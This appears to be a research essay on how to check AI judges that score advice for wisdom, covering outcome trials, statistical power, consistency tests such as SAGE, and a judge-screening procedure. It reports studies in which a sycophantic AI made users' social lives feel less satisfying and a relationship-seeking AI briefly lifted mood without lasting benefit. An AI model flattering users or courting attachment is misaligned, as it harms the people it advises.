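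Planted differences can show that a judge ignores a particular quality. They are much weaker evidence that it recognises wisdom, since people can plant only the faults they already know about. The test would not cover an adviser that found a better option than any the counsellors had thought of.

### Following people who took the advice

Outcomes are the most independent check, because they depend on what happens to people rather than on what anyone thinks of the text. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial that measured outcomes for the UK AI Security Institute, with 2,302 people representative of the UK population. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*,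 the researchers asked two weeks after the conversation, and the figure was 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* reports that many people followed GPT-4o's advice, but that the advice had no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation. A judge could have rated the same advice as very wise, and this result wouldn't show that the judge was wrong. Good career advice may take years to help, and its benefits may never show up in answers to a question about well-being.

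The trial compared advice with ordinary conversation. To check a judge, a developer would need to randomly assign people to an adviser that the judge rates highly or to one that it rates poorly, then compare how they fare. A correlation in existing chat logs would not be enough, because someone with an easy problem is likely to get a tidy, high-scoring answer and also likely to be fine two weeks later, whatever the answer said.

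*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closer to the right design. The researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about actions "of questionable wisdom" that they had taken or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers recorded what people did with the advice and how satisfied they were with their social lives. Over time, people with the sycophantic AI found human interaction more effortful and less satisfying.

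Such a result can support a judge that marks advice down for flattery, because the harm appeared outside the conversation. It gives less support to a judge of wisdom, because people can come to feel differently about their friends in three weeks without learning whether ending a particular friendship was a mistake.

The delay before outcomes are known is a problem because early reactions can mislead. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that people felt about 2.5 percentage points more positive while talking to an AI designed to seek a relationship with them than to one designed to avoid it. The effect faded over repeated conversations and brought no improvement in psychosocial health. A developer who measured mood right after each conversation would have chosen the wrong version. But if the developer waits five years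 to see how the move abroad went, the adviser will be long out of use.

The next obstacle is luck, since someone can decide wisely about the job and still lose it when the company fails. Luck averages out, but it may take a great many people. Suppose wise advice raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55% among those who follow it, and does nothing for those who don't. If everyone followed it, a trial comparing one pair of advisers on one kind of dilemma would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need about 2,800 per group if 75% followed the advice, and about 4,300 if 60% did.

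No one can see what would have happened to a particular person if they had chosen differently. If someone goes abroad and their relationship ends, it might have ended anyway. Random assignment solves this problem for groups, since the two groups would have done equally well on average without the advice. But a judge has to score single replies, and random assignment can't show which of those were wise.

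People also disagree about what counts as a good outcome. If the person's career does very well but the relationship ends, one researcher could record a success and another a failure. The person's own view may have changed because the move changed what they value. If the partner's well-being counts, the trial must also follow the partner, who never agreed to take part.

Where people largely agree on the goal, researchers can sometimes calculate the consequences of advice instead of waiting to observe them. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes work by the economist Taha Choukhmane, who compared AI advice on saving, spending and investing with recommendations derived from standard economic models. Following the AI's advice would bring people closer to those recommendations overall, but the AI handled some things poorly, such as adjusting spending after a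 change in income. In an article for Stanford's business school, Blumberg (2026) reports that the AI's recommendations lead to less wealth when women or people with less financial knowledge write the prompts.

A developer could give a judge such pairs of recommendations without saying who had asked. If the judge scores them equally although one leaves the asker considerably poorer, it is missing a difference that can be calculated. But even this calculation assumes a view of what people should want, and someone who saves less to support a parent isn't necessarily making a mistake. There is no comparable calculation for the choice between a job and a partner.

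### Checking a judge without any right answers

The cheapest checks use only the judge's own verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, the source of the earlier figures on swapped answers, presents a set of such checks called SAGE. A full run takes 19,500 judgments and costs less than $7 with an inexpensive model.

SAGE can show that some verdicts are wrong without identifying which ones. If the answers have a true order, a judge has made at least as many mistakes as the number of verdicts that would have to change to fit a single ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on close answers needed an average of 4.1 changes in 30, as reported earlier, so at least 14% of them were wrong. Llama 3.1 8B's needed an average of 8.9, so at least 30% were wrong.

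These are minimum error rates, and there is no matching maximum. The judge that always picks the longer answer passes every swap test and produces a perfectly consistent ranking. But if the wiser of two answers to some dilemma is always the shorter one, all 30 of the judge's verdicts on that dilemma are wrong.

More consistent judges are often more accurate. Across the 13 judges, inconsistency on SAGE had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on questions where the researchers had correct labels, and 0.80 with errors on a set of attractive but wrong answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* therefore proposes consistency as a stand-in for accuracy. This is reasonable for general questions, where a more capable model tends to be both more consistent and more often right, but the argument is weaker for wisdom. A judge could become more consistent by applying one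 standard more strictly, and the correlation does not show that the standard is a good one.

Different consistency checks can also favour different judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pairwise verdicts flipped least often when the answers swapped places, but on the close answers they matched its pointwise scores only 32.5% of the time. GPT-5-Chat's verdicts flipped far more often, but they matched its pointwise scores 41.5% of the time.

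Repeating the same question is an even weaker check. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small judges scored 300 answers to general questions three times each, from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Nine people also scored the answers, and the judges' scores correlated with the people's average at only 0.28 and 0.34. Llama's scores were 23 points too high on average.

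The human raters agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.97, so disagreement among them can't explain the gap. Such agreement is unusual, and may be because the answers came from a tiny model and were probably often plainly bad. By the formula of Dorner and colleagues, a judge with a correlation of 0.34 would make 200 human ratings as informative as at most about 226, however steady its scores are.

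DeShong and colleagues combined several checks into a screening procedure for choosing a judge before experts get involved. They first decide which qualities a judge can score, then look for unusable output, such as missing scores or full marks for everything. They also compare the candidates with two large commercial judges, test for favouritism, and check whether the choice of judge affects which coach is chosen. In the last stage, which they have planned but not carried out, experts will grade the answers independently. A Claude model wrote all the training scenarios and reference answers, and no expert reviewed them.

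Their standard for similarity was fairly easy to meet. A candidate passed on a quality if its rank correlation with the two commercial judges was not detectably lower than the commercial judges' correlation with each other, which was only 0.34 to 0.58, depending on the quality. On relevance it was 0.56, and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it passed with about 0.40 because the difference was too uncertain to count. Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B each passed on six of the seven qualities, and Granite-4.2-30B passed on one. The researchers say that a pass isn't proof of equivalence.

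GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39% of one coach's replies for containing invented claims, while the other four judges flagged between 4.5% and 20%. Across 400 replies from the two coaches, it raised 39 flags that no other judge supported. It could be too suspicious, or it could be the only judge that noticed real errors, and the screen's results don't show which. If only one judge of a piece of advice noticed that nobody had asked the partner, it would look just as odd. DeShong and colleagues plan to include the unsupported flags in the expert review, and an expert could read those 39 replies in a day.
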